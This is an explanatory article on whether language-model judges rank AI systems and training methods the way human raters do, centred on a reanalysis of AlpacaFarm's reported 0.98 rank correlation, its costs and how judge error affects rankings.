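# Ranking methods with a simulated human evaluator: when a cheap model judge agrees with people and when it does not

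## Model judges and the ranking of methods

A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to pick the better of two answers, or to score a single answer, in place of a human rater. Developers use such judges to compare systems (particular models) and methods (procedures for training a model or for selecting among its outputs). They give every system the same few hundred instructions and rank the systems by the judge's picks. Han and Kim (2026) describe this practice as routine in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. It costs far less than paying people, but the saving is worthwhile only if the ranking roughly matches the one people would have produced.

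Human evaluators are needed because most of what users ask of a chat system has no answer key. One of the test instructions in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for experiments on training with human feedback, is to write an essay on the causes of the Great Depression, which a program can't mark as it would a multiple-choice test. Tests with an answer key can also miss differences that any user would notice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations. Both correctly answered a question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest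 rates, inflation and employment.

Researchers show a person one instruction and two answers, without saying which system wrote which, and ask which answer they prefer. AlpacaFarm required crowdworkers to choose one of the two, while other set-ups allow a tie. One such choice, by a person or a model judge, is a verdict. A verdict records a preference, not correctness, and a rater may well choose an answer for its length or tone. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind AlpacaFarm, wrote that it did not know how much of its own best models' gain came from style and how much from better facts.

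Collecting human verdicts is slow, and every new evaluation costs money. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for people to evaluate a single model on 805 instructions, and a developer who tries twenty variants would pay that twenty times. Their model judges produced a thousand verdicts for $12.

### What the judge does

A language model can take the rater's place without new training. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the instruction, the two answers and some guidance on what makes an answer good, and the model replies with a choice. In Han and Kim's version, which is typical, the prompt leaves out the names of the systems. The judge briefly gives its reasons, then chooses answer A, answer B or a tie on the last line. Han and Kim ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, because many judges lean towards whichever answer comes first (or second). A system won only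 if both runs picked it, and any other result counted as a tie.

A judge can also score one answer at a time, say from one to ten. This takes fewer judgments when there are many systems, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may fail to separate answers of nearly equal quality and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

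The common practice of using a language model as a judge goes back largely to the 2023 paper "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", which named it "LLM-as-a-judge". The paper compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous systems. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

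### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to get from verdicts to a ranking is to compare every system with the same opponent, the reference system. In AlpacaFarm this was Davinci003, an OpenAI model of about the same quality as the models under test. A system's win rate is the share of instructions on which the rater or judge picks its answer over the reference's:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of instructions

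A system that wins on 443 of 805 instructions, with no ties, has a win rate of 55%. The researcher computes the win rate of every system and ranks the systems by it.

The alternative is to compare every system with every other. For ten systems and 500 instructions, with both answer orders, that takes 500 × 10 × 9 = 45,000 verdicts, while comparing each system with a separate reference takes 10,000. Using a reference could in principle make the ranking less accurate, because one system may do better than another against the reference but lose to it in a direct comparison. In practice the loss of accuracy seems to be small. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that, for most strong judges, the ranking matched the human one about as well with a reference system as with all the pairs.

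Raw win rates mislead when systems have faced different opponents, because a system that faced weak opponents looks better than it is. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a positive strength *p*ᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, and the systems are then ranked by strength. The model changes the ranking little if every system has been compared with every other on the same instructions. Gao and colleagues got mostly the same order from Bradley–Terry strengths as from plain win rates.

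### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Suppose that people and a judge have each compared five invented systems with the same reference.

| System | Human win rate | Judge win rate | Human rank | Judge rank | Difference *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 55% | 51% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 53% | 54% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 41% | 38% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 20% | 12% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

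The judge's win rate differs from the human win rate for all five systems, by as much as eight points, but the order is the same except that B and C are swapped. Ranking agreement depends only on the order, and there are two common measures of it.

Spearman's rho starts from how many places each system has moved. With *n* systems and no tied ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

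Kendall's tau starts from pairs of systems. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*), subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders (*D*), and divides by the number of all pairs:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Five systems make ten pairs. Only B and C have changed places, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Variants of both formulas handle tied ranks.

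The same two rankings thus score 0.9 on one measure and 0.8 on the other, so a rho from one paper is not directly comparable with a tau from another. Tau is easier to convert into a number of misordered pairs. Han and Kim ranked nine systems, which make 36 pairs. Their best judges reached a tau of 0.889, which means two pairs were in the wrong order. A tau of 0.667 means six were. The corresponding rhos were 0.967 and 0.783.

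These measures ignore the size of a mistake in win-rate terms. B and C are two points apart in the human column, so few people would mind seeing them swapped, but the score would be the same if they were ten points apart. The effect of one mistake also depends on the number of systems. Swapping two neighbours lowers rho by 0.1 among five systems and by less than 0.02 among nine, so a figure such as 0.95 means little unless the reader knows how many systems were ranked.

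### The methods under comparison

Much of the evidence on model judges concerns a handful of training methods. They all start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer further trains a model that has learned from general text, using instructions paired with good answers. The next steps use judgments about pairs of that model's answers.

- **Reward model.** A second model that learns from the verdicts to give any answer a numerical score, and so stands in for the rater during training. It is an ingredient of the three methods below.
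- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization). A reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the fine-tuned model, step by step, so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
- **Best-of-*n*.** The fine-tuned model stays as it is; for each instruction it generates *n* answers, and the one with the highest reward-model score goes to the user. AlpacaFarm used *n* = 1,024 as its standard setting.
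- **Expert iteration.** The developer runs best-of-*n* on new instructions and then fine-tunes the model on the winning answers, so that the finished model needs only one attempt.

The same method, such as PPO, produces different models when run on different sets of verdicts, and one model may be much worse than another.

### Three questions about agreement

"The judge agrees with people" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

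Agreement can mean that the judge and people choose the same answer from the same pair. The 80% in Zheng and colleagues measures this verdict-level agreement. When ties are not allowed, coin-flipping would give 50%, so some papers instead report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A target of 100% is not sensible either, because people often disagree with one another about the same pair.

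Agreement can also mean ranking agreement, measured by rho or tau, where the judge puts a set of finished systems in the same order as people do. High verdict-level agreement doesn't guarantee this, because a judge that is usually right can still misplace a system if its few errors all go against that system. Conversely, errors in single verdicts can cancel out over hundreds of instructions and leave the order intact. For this reason, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) object in *JuStRank* to the habit of testing judges on answers without regard to which system wrote them. Gao and colleagues tested the difference on AlpacaFarm's human verdicts. They ranked candidate judge models twice on the same instructions and systems, once by how often each judge picked the answer that people picked, and once by how well it reproduced the human ranking of systems. The two orders of judges differed substantially,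 so choosing a judge by its accuracy on single pairs may not yield the one that ranks systems best.

Ranking agreement also depends on the human reference, meaning the human verdicts or leaderboard that the judge's ranking is compared with. Some papers use Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard, where people voted on different instructions from the ones the judge saw, so a mismatch may come from the instructions rather than the judge. Others, including Han and Kim, use human votes on the same pairs the judge saw.

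The third meaning concerns methods. Suppose a developer wants to know whether PPO or best-of-*n* will work better with human feedback, and tries both with a judge to save money. The judge's verdicts are then used both to train the methods and to rank the results. To produce the models for release, the developer would run the methods again on human verdicts, so the order of the methods needs to stay the same in that rerun. A leaderboard of finished systems can't show whether it does, because each system appears only once, trained on whatever feedback its makers used.

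A judge's slight preference for some feature of an answer may barely change a ranking of systems that never trained on its verdicts, but a method that does train on them can learn to produce that feature. This can distort the ranking even when the judge usually agrees with people on single pairs. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the noisier mixture of judges they used for training. But when they used that prompt for both training and evaluation, best-of-*n* came out well ahead of PPO, in strong disagreement with the results from human feedback.

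Checking the ranking of methods directly is expensive because it requires human verdicts for both training and evaluation, and a second training run for each method. AlpacaFarm did this for several of its methods and spent $3,000 on the training verdicts alone. Its headline Spearman correlation of 0.98 comes from that comparison.

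## How AlpacaFarm obtained 0.98

AlpacaFarm ran the same experiment twice. In the first run, prompted language models provided the judgments used for training and compared the trained models. In the second, crowdworkers did both. Each run gave every system a win rate, and 0.98 is the Spearman correlation between the two resulting rankings. Several systems were already finished before the experiment began, so only the rater differed between runs for those systems.

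### The two runs

Both runs started with Meta's base model LLaMA 7B and the Alpaca data, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The procedure had five steps.

1. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the instructions and their answers. Every method they tested started from the resulting model, SFT 10k.
2. SFT 10k generated pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions.
3. The simulated annotators, as AlpacaFarm calls its model judges, picked the better answer in each pair. Crowdworkers also gave verdicts on SFT 10k's answers to these instructions.
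4. The researchers trained each method on the simulated verdicts and tuned its settings there. They then trained some of the methods again on the human verdicts, trying only the range of settings that had worked in simulation.
5. Each finished model answered 805 test instructions, and a rater compared every answer with the one from Davinci003, the reference system. Simulated annotators rated the models from the simulated run, and crowdworkers rated those from the human run.

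Step 4 matches how a developer would use the simulator, with tuning done in simulation because verdicts are cheap there. The settings did not carry over exactly to human feedback. The researchers settled on a weight of 0.002 in simulation and 0.02 with human feedback for PPO's penalty on straying from the starting model. They attribute such differences to the reward models, whose scores are on different scales. A developer who moves from simulation to human feedback will therefore probably need to retune some settings, even if the order of the methods holds.

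The 805 test instructions came from five public collections: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Most are casual chatbot requests, such as asking for toy ideas or help with untidy handwriting.

### Thirteen simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a combination of a model and a prompt. AlpacaFarm has thirteen, of which five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. The prompts differ in how many worked examples they contain, in the format of the reply and in how many comparisons the model handles at once. One GPT-4 prompt tells the model to prefer long answers, and another tells it to prefer short ones. AlpacaFarm also samples the models' replies with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on the same pair. It shuffles the order of the two answers to offset the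 models' preference for the first.

ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better, even when the prompt required a choice. AlpacaFarm therefore lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both", and asked for the verdict in a fixed data format with a short explanation.

Crowdworkers disagree with one another and with themselves, so Dubois and colleagues varied the simulated annotators to make their feedback inconsistent to a similar degree. Most of the disagreement within the pool came from the choice of underlying model, with the GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 annotators forming visible clusters.

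AlpacaFarm used its pool of thirteen annotators unchanged for evaluation. For training, it replaced half of their verdicts with coin flips, because without this noise the simulation failed to show over-optimization, in which training too far against an imperfect stand-in for preference makes real preference fall. Half of the coin flips match the verdict they replace, so the noise reverses about a quarter of all verdicts.

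### The crowdworkers

AlpacaFarm's human judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty-four candidates took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the paper's five student authors had agreed. The researchers kept the 16 who matched the authors' choices more than 70% of the time. Median pay was $21 an hour.

AlpacaFarm instructed workers to consider whether each answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they liked better. Workers could mark one answer as better or only slightly better. They chose "slightly" for about 18% of the pairs, and AlpacaFarm treated those verdicts like any others.

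While the work was under way, the researchers compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which is chance level and far below the rest, so the researchers stopped working with this person and discarded the verdicts. The decision is understandable, but the researchers had used a model from the judge pool to help decide whose verdicts counted as the human reference, and they then scored the judges against that reference. A careful worker with unusual taste might have looked the same as a careless one. Dropping one worker out of sixteen probably changed the win rates very little, but a larger project that screened its raters this way could inflate its own agreement figures.

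It is not quite clear how many people provided the human reference. Sixteen passed the test and one left, but Dubois and colleagues count 13 crowdworkers in their discussion of limitations. Either way, the group is small, and its members were selected for agreeing with five Stanford students.

### Recomputing the correlation

Ten systems have a win rate from both runs. Four are methods that learn from verdicts: PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, which continues fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair. SFT 52k is LLaMA 7B after fine-tuning on the whole Alpaca data set. Davinci001 is an older OpenAI model.

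| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank | Same model in both runs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | 1 | 1 | yes |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | 2 | 3 | yes |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 3 | 2 | no |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | 4 | 4 | no |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5 | 5 | no |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | 6 | 7 | yes |
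| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | 7 | 6 | yes |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | 8 | 8 | no |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | 9 | 9 | yes |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | 10 | 10 | yes |

The two orders differ by two swaps between neighbours: ChatGPT with PPO, and SFT 52k with SFT 10k. Each swap moves two systems by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (10 × 99) = 1 − 24/990 = 0.976

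This rounds to the published 0.98. Ten systems make 45 pairs, of which 43 are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (43 − 2) / 45 = 0.91.

The abstract refers to eleven models rather than ten. If the eleventh had the same rank in both runs, rho would be 0.982, which also rounds to the reported 0.98. The missing system may be Davinci003, which Dubois and colleagues named as one of the plotted points in a talk in October 2023. However, that would not fit the published figure. Davinci003 has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, which would put it third in the simulated order and fifth in the human one, and rho would drop to about 0.945.

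Some of the 45 pairs were very easy to rank. GPT-4 came first by more than 14 points in both runs, and LLaMA 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, came last by at least 13. These two systems appear in 17 of the pairs, and almost any sensible rater would have ordered all 17 correctly.

### How much of the figure concerns methods

The 0.98 combines two kinds of evidence, which the last column of the table separates. In six rows, the judges and the crowdworkers rated the same finished model. The researchers trained the four methods that learn from verdicts separately for each run, so only those four test whether the order stays the same after retraining on human feedback.

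Dubois and colleagues give a second correlation in the caption to their main plot. Without the models they did not train themselves (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B), the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Six systems remain, and the only swap is between the two SFT models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.943

Tau is 13/15, or 0.87. The caption also gives an R² of 0.83 for the win rates, and the six rows reproduce that value too.

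The 0.94 figure still includes two models, SFT 10k and SFT 52k, that had only supervised fine-tuning and did not learn from preference judgments. The runs rank the other four identically: PPO first, then best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME. However, four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect match about 4% of the time. Part of the order was also predictable, because expert iteration imitates best-of-*n* and was unlikely to beat it.

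Three more methods have a simulated win rate but no human one:

- Quark sorts a model's answers by reward-model score and trains on the best group. It won 35.6% of its comparisons.
- Binary reward conditioning labels each training answer as preferred or not, then asks the model for answers of the preferred kind. It won 32.4%.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It won 46.8%, the same as PPO.

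AlpacaFarm skipped the human evaluation of Quark and reward conditioning because both had done badly in development. That saved money but weakened the validation. A simulator can mislead developers into choosing a method that people turn out not to like, or into discarding one that would have worked well with human feedback. A test that drops methods with poor early results can hardly detect the second mistake. Only one method that did poorly in simulation, Binary FeedME, still had a human run, and it did poorly there too.

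The conference version of the paper does not include DPO, and the later version reports only a simulated result for it. DPO's tie with PPO is the closest result in the simulation, and the human evaluation cannot separate the two methods because it did not include DPO.

### What the ranks hide

Measured by win rate, the swap between ChatGPT and PPO is much larger than the one between the two SFT models. The judges put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, while the crowdworkers put it 2.2 points behind.

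Dubois and colleagues were surprised that people preferred a small fine-tuned LLaMA model to ChatGPT, and they blame a length cap. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that the comparisons would fit into the simulated annotators' prompts. ChatGPT's answers then averaged 333 characters, while those of the PPO models trained with human feedback averaged 624 to 683 at the stages of training where PPO did best. Human and simulated annotators both tended to prefer longer answers. In support, they cite a comparison without the cap, by a slightly different judge, in which ChatGPT beat Davinci003 89% of the time and the PPO model beat it 44% of the time.

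The cap is a good explanation for ChatGPT's modest human win rate, but a poor one for the disagreement between the judges and the crowdworkers. Both groups read the same short ChatGPT answers, and they preferred the longer answer about equally often (64% of the time for the judges and 62% for people). If brevity hurt ChatGPT, it should have done so with both groups.

Two other things probably contributed to the swap. First, the simulated judges favour answers from their own underlying model, a bias AlpacaFarm acknowledges. Nine of the thirteen judges use GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and these two systems scored about nine points higher with the judges than with people. Every other system except LLaMA 7B scored lower with the judges. Second, the PPO row contains two different models. When crowdworkers rated the best PPO model from the simulated run, it won only 43% of its comparisons, about ten points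 below ChatGPT. People and judges therefore agree that ChatGPT is better than that model. The swap arises because PPO did much better when trained on human feedback than on simulated feedback.

The SFT swap has no such complication, since both runs used the same two models. SFT 10k's win rate was 3.6 points higher than SFT 52k's with human evaluators and 2.5 points lower with the simulated judges. Neither gap is large relative to the standard error of about 1.7 points on each win rate.

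AlpacaFarm calls neither swap a major mistake, on the grounds that SFT 52k should not be much worse than SFT 10k and a 7B model should not beat ChatGPT by much. Both expectations are reasonable. But this reasoning favors the judges' ranking over the crowdworkers' in the only two places where the rankings differ, even though the crowdworkers were supposed to be the standard. If the crowdworkers' verdicts are doubtful there, they are also weaker evidence in the places where they match the judges'.

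Ranks also don't show how much a method helps, which developers often want to know. Each method's gain over the common starting point, SFT 10k, is its win rate minus SFT 10k's.

| Method | Gain in the simulated run | Gain in the human run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | +10.1 points | +10.8 points |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The simulation was almost exactly right for PPO. It predicted a useful improvement from expert iteration, but with human feedback the gain was smaller than the standard error of either win rate. Binary FeedME looked harmless in simulation but made the model worse in the human run. A developer using the simulation would have picked the best of the four methods correctly, but would have been misled about whether expert iteration was worth an extra training run.

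### Agreement on single verdicts

AlpacaFarm also measured how often the judges and people chose the same answer. Four crowdworkers gave verdicts on each of about 650 pairs. One crowdworker's verdict matched the majority of the other three 66% of the time, and a verdict from the evaluation pool matched a three-person majority 65% of the time. By this measure, one verdict from the pool is about as good as one from a crowdworker.

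It is a low standard, not far above chance. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 80% of the time, but on different questions and systems, where people also agreed with one another more often.

AlpacaEval, a later evaluation tool from the same group, compares many judges on these human verdicts. Always choosing the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt from AlpacaFarm matched it 66.4% of the time. Despite this small difference in agreement, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.27 for the length rule and 0.85 for the GPT-4 prompt. The 65% agreement is therefore weak support for the ranking result, which has to rest on the comparison of win rates. AlpacaEval cautions that these correlations cover only nine models and are not very reliable, and the same caution applies almost equally to a correlation over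 ten.

AlpacaFarm's 0.98 is easy to confuse with the 0.98 correlation between a length-corrected version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard and Chatbot Arena. The AlpacaEval figure concerns finished systems, uses a different human reference, and involves no simulated training.

### The check against real requests

A ranking on 805 instructions from public collections is of little use if real users ask for other things. Dubois and colleagues therefore collected about 300,000 queries from the public demo of Alpaca, an earlier model that Stanford had put online in March 2023. The terms of use did not allow them to publish the queries, so they used the queries as a guide when combining the public collections. They also selected 200 of the queries by hand, leaving out any that contained personal information, were toxic or unsafe, or asked about the chatbot itself.

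The simulated annotators then evaluated the same systems on the 200 demo instructions. The win rates closely matched those on the 805 instructions, with an r² of 0.97. Because the simulated annotators produced both sets of win rates, this check shows that the two sets of instructions are similar in difficulty and kind, but not whether people would rank the systems the same way on real requests.

The r² also somewhat overstates the agreement, because the systems range from about 10% to about 80% and a few large gaps dominate the correlation. In the conference version, Dubois and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.90 for the same plot. For eleven systems, this means the squared rank differences sum to 22, compared with 4 in the main result. Changing the instructions therefore changed the ranking more than replacing simulated feedback and judges with people did. Much of this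 reordering may be chance, since there were only 200 instructions and several systems were a few points apart, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact order in the middle of the table.

### What the simulation costs

The claim that simulated feedback is fifty times cheaper is true of the training verdicts and overstated for evaluation. The prices per 1,000 comparisons are:

| Source of verdicts | Cost per 1,000 | Saving |
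| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | $300 | – |
| Evaluation pool | $12 | 25 times |
| Training pool | $6 | 50 times |

The training pool costs half as much because half of its labels are assigned by coin flip, which needs no call to a language model. Someone who only wants to rank finished systems will use the evaluation pool, which cuts the cost by a factor of 25, from $242 to about $10 per system for the 805 test instructions.

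Dubois and colleagues also give a ratio of 45 in the conference version, where they compare the cost of a whole experiment, $70 in simulation against $3,150 with people. The $70 matches the sum of roughly $60 for 10,000 training verdicts and $10 for one evaluation. Stanford CRFM also used the 45-fold figure when it launched AlpacaFarm, and said the whole simulated process cost $200 and took 24 hours. In the October 2023 talk, the researchers quoted $14 against $2,000 per 1,000 labels, a ratio of more than 140. The $2,000 does not match their own accounts, since $242 for 805 comparisons works out at $300 per 1,000.

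The time saving is similar. AlpacaEval lists 36,800 seconds (about ten hours) for crowdworkers to make 1,000 comparisons, and under 15 minutes for the single GPT-4 prompt. These figures exclude the computing cost of training the models, which is the same whoever makes the comparisons.

### Limits of the validation

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The instructions are fairly simple and single-turn, and all the models they fine-tuned started from LLaMA 7B. They used few crowdworkers, whose preferences, including a preference for long answers, may not match those of people in general. Stanford CRFM likewise stressed that the results were specific to the evaluation data and the pool of annotators.

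The researchers also assumed that the judge is much more capable than the models it judges. This held in their experiment because GPT-4 was far ahead of a 7B model in 2023. It fails for a developer working on the strongest models, who has no better model to use as a judge. The researchers say that the original result does not cover this case, and they suggest studying what happens when the same model is both judge and learner.

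The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly because the original pool of judges cannot be reassembled. OpenAI scheduled the withdrawal of Davinci003, which was the reference system and the model behind four of the thirteen annotators, for 4 January 2024 (*GPT-4 API general availability*). Davinci003's answers are stored as text, so new systems can still be compared with them. But anyone who builds a substitute pool has to check it against people again, because the 0.98 applies only to the original pool.

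## Why many wrong verdicts can still give the right ranking

AlpacaFarm's judges matched the human majority on only 65% of single verdicts, yet they ranked the systems almost as people did. Part of the reason is that if a judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every system, the win rates move closer together but stay in the same order. AlpacaFarm's win rates do not show this narrowing, so something else also contributed to the agreement in rankings.

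### The error-rate formula

Take a system that faces a fixed reference system, with no ties. People prefer its answer in a share *w* of the comparisons. The judge can go wrong in two ways:

- People prefer the system, and the judge picks the reference. This happens at rate *e*₁.
- People prefer the reference, and the judge picks the system. This happens at rate *e*₀.

So the judge picks the system in a share 1 − *e*₁ of the comparisons it won with people, and in a share *e*₀ of those it lost. Its judged win rate *q* is

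*q* = (1 − *e*₁)*w* + *e*₀(1 − *w*) = *e*₀ + (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)*w*

Lee, Zeng and colleagues use the same relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and trace the correction for it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

If the error is even, meaning that *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the same for every system, then *q* is a linear function of *w* with slope 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁. When the two rates sum to less than one, the slope is positive, so a system with a higher human win rate always has a higher judged win rate. When they sum to exactly one, as with coin-flipping, every system gets the same *q*, and when they sum to more than one, the ranking is reversed.

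If the judge errs 35% of the time whichever system people prefer, which corresponds to AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement, the formula becomes *q* = 0.35 + 0.30*w*. A system that people prefer in 45% of comparisons then gets a judged win rate of 48.5%, and one that they prefer in 55% gets 51.5%. The order is still right even though more than a third of the verdicts are wrong, but the gap between the two systems shrinks from ten points to three.

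The two error rates can differ. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of solutions to maths and reasoning problems. Among the top three judges, 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. A lenient judge like this shifts every win rate upwards. With *e*₀ at 45% and *e*₁ at 25%, the same two systems score 58.5% and 61.5%. The order and the gap haven't changed, but both systems now appear to beat the reference, even though people preferred the reference to one of them.

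In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the share of answers that passed a fixed threshold depended on how strict the judge was, but the order of the systems stayed stable across all the judges. The comparison was only between judges, so people might still have ordered the systems differently.

Dubois and colleagues used the same reasoning when they left their artificial noise out of the evaluation. Reversing a random 25% of the verdicts would have halved every gap between methods without changing their ranking. GPT-4's 79.0% would have become 64.5%, and LLaMA 7B's 11.3% would have become about 31%.

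### Noise and bias

A smaller gap takes more verdicts to detect. The usual 95% test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. With *n* independent verdicts per system, that means

*n* = 1.96² × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)²

This comes to about 190 verdicts per system for human win rates of 45% and 55%, and about 2,130 for the judged win rates of 48.5% and 51.5%. The second number is roughly eleven times the first because the required number of verdicts is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, and 1/0.30² is about 11. The observed gap falls below its expected value about half the time, so a researcher who wants an 80% chance of a significant result needs about twice as many verdicts in both cases.

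At AlpacaFarm's prices, 2,130 judge verdicts still cost less than 190 human ones. But the judge verdicts have to come from different instructions, and AlpacaFarm has only 805. Having the judge compare the same pair again mostly measures the judge's inconsistency.

A ranking can be right without being statistically secure. On 805 instructions, a judge with an even error rate of 35% would put these two systems in the right order about 89% of the time, if the verdicts on the two systems were independent.

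More verdicts help only with noise, and a biased judge can still easily overturn the three-point gap. If the judge favours the weaker system enough to add more than three points to its judged win rate, the order reverses, and extra verdicts only make the wrong order look more certain.

Such a bias may barely change the judge's accuracy, even when it reverses the ranking. Suppose both error rates stay at 35% for the stronger system. For the weaker system, which people prefer in 45% of its comparisons, the judge wrongly picks it in 40% of those it should lose and wrongly rejects it in 30% of those it should win. Its judged win rate is then 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 53.5%, two points above the stronger system's 51.5%. The judge still agrees with people on 64.5% of the weaker system's comparisons, compared with 65% when both error rates were 35%.

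The more accurate a judge is, the more bias it takes to reverse a ranking. With 10% error in both directions, the measured gap between two systems is 80% of the true gap. Bias toward the worse system must therefore exceed eight points to reverse systems that are ten points apart, but only 1.6 points to reverse systems two points apart. Han and Kim cite a 2025 paper by Dorner and colleagues which shows that bias can change a ranking even when the judge's accuracy is high.

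Error that is uneven across systems does change rankings in practice. Lee and colleagues compared judges with human votes on six Chatbot Arena models and found that raw judge verdicts could distort the human ranking. Error spread evenly across the models could do that only by chance.

It is hard to tell from the ranking alone whether a judge's errors are spread evenly across systems. For each judge, Han and Kim simulated a version with the same rates of ties and agreement with voters, but with the disagreements scattered at random. The real judge's Kendall's tau fell within the simulation's 95% range every time, even for the worst judge, whose tau was only 0.17. But with nine systems, tau is too coarse to separate random from systematic error, so this doesn't show that the real disagreements were random. The judges' leanings appeared only when the verdicts were compared by system provider.

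### Where AlpacaFarm departs from the formula

If AlpacaFarm's judges had erred 35% of the time in both directions on every system, no judged win rate could have been below 35% or above 65%. The actual ones ran from 11% to 79%. The comparison is cleanest for the six systems whose finished models were the same in both runs:

| System | Human win rate | Judged win rate by the formula | Actual judged win rate |
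| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 6.5% | 37.0% | 11.3% |
| Davinci001 | 32.5% | 44.8% | 24.4% |
| SFT 52k | 40.7% | 47.2% | 39.2% |
| SFT 10k | 44.3% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| ChatGPT | 52.9% | 50.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.8% | 55.9% | 79.0% |

A straight line fitted to the actual figures has a slope of about 1.1, but the formula requires 0.30. Other constant error rates wouldn't help much, since error can only lower the slope below one.

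The error rates must therefore have differed between systems, and we can calculate the minimum difference from the win rates. People preferred the reference, Davinci003, to LLaMA 7B on 93.5% of the instructions. The judges picked LLaMA 7B on only 11.3% of all instructions, so even if every one of those picks was a mistake, *e*₀ was at most 11.3/93.5, or 12%. For GPT-4, people preferred the reference on 30.2% of the instructions, but the judges did so on only 21.0%. The judges must have picked GPT-4 where people preferred the reference on at least 9.2% of the instructions, so *e*₀ was at least 9.2/30.2, or 30%.

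The most likely reason is that the judge errs more often when the two answers are close in quality. LLaMA 7B often produces an answer that any rater would reject, and then the judge and people agree. When both answers are decent, people disagree among themselves, so no judge can match all of them. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study of text ranking by Brocai and Becker in which disagreement was also concentrated on pairs of similar quality.

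Much of what counts as judge error on close pairs is disagreement among people. Suppose a system gives the more popular answer on 70 of 100 instructions, and people split 60–40 each time. Its human win rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would contradict 40% of individual votes and report a win rate of 70%. The formula, with 40% error in both directions, would predict 50.8%. A judge as inconsistent as people, choosing the more popular answer 60% of the time, would agree with individual votes just 52% of the time but still report a win rate of 54%.

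AlpacaFarm's pool probably fell between these two imaginary judges. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single verdict disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for the crowdworkers, 26% for the pool, and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. A pool slightly more consistent than the crowdworkers would widen the gaps slightly, which fits the slope of 1.1.

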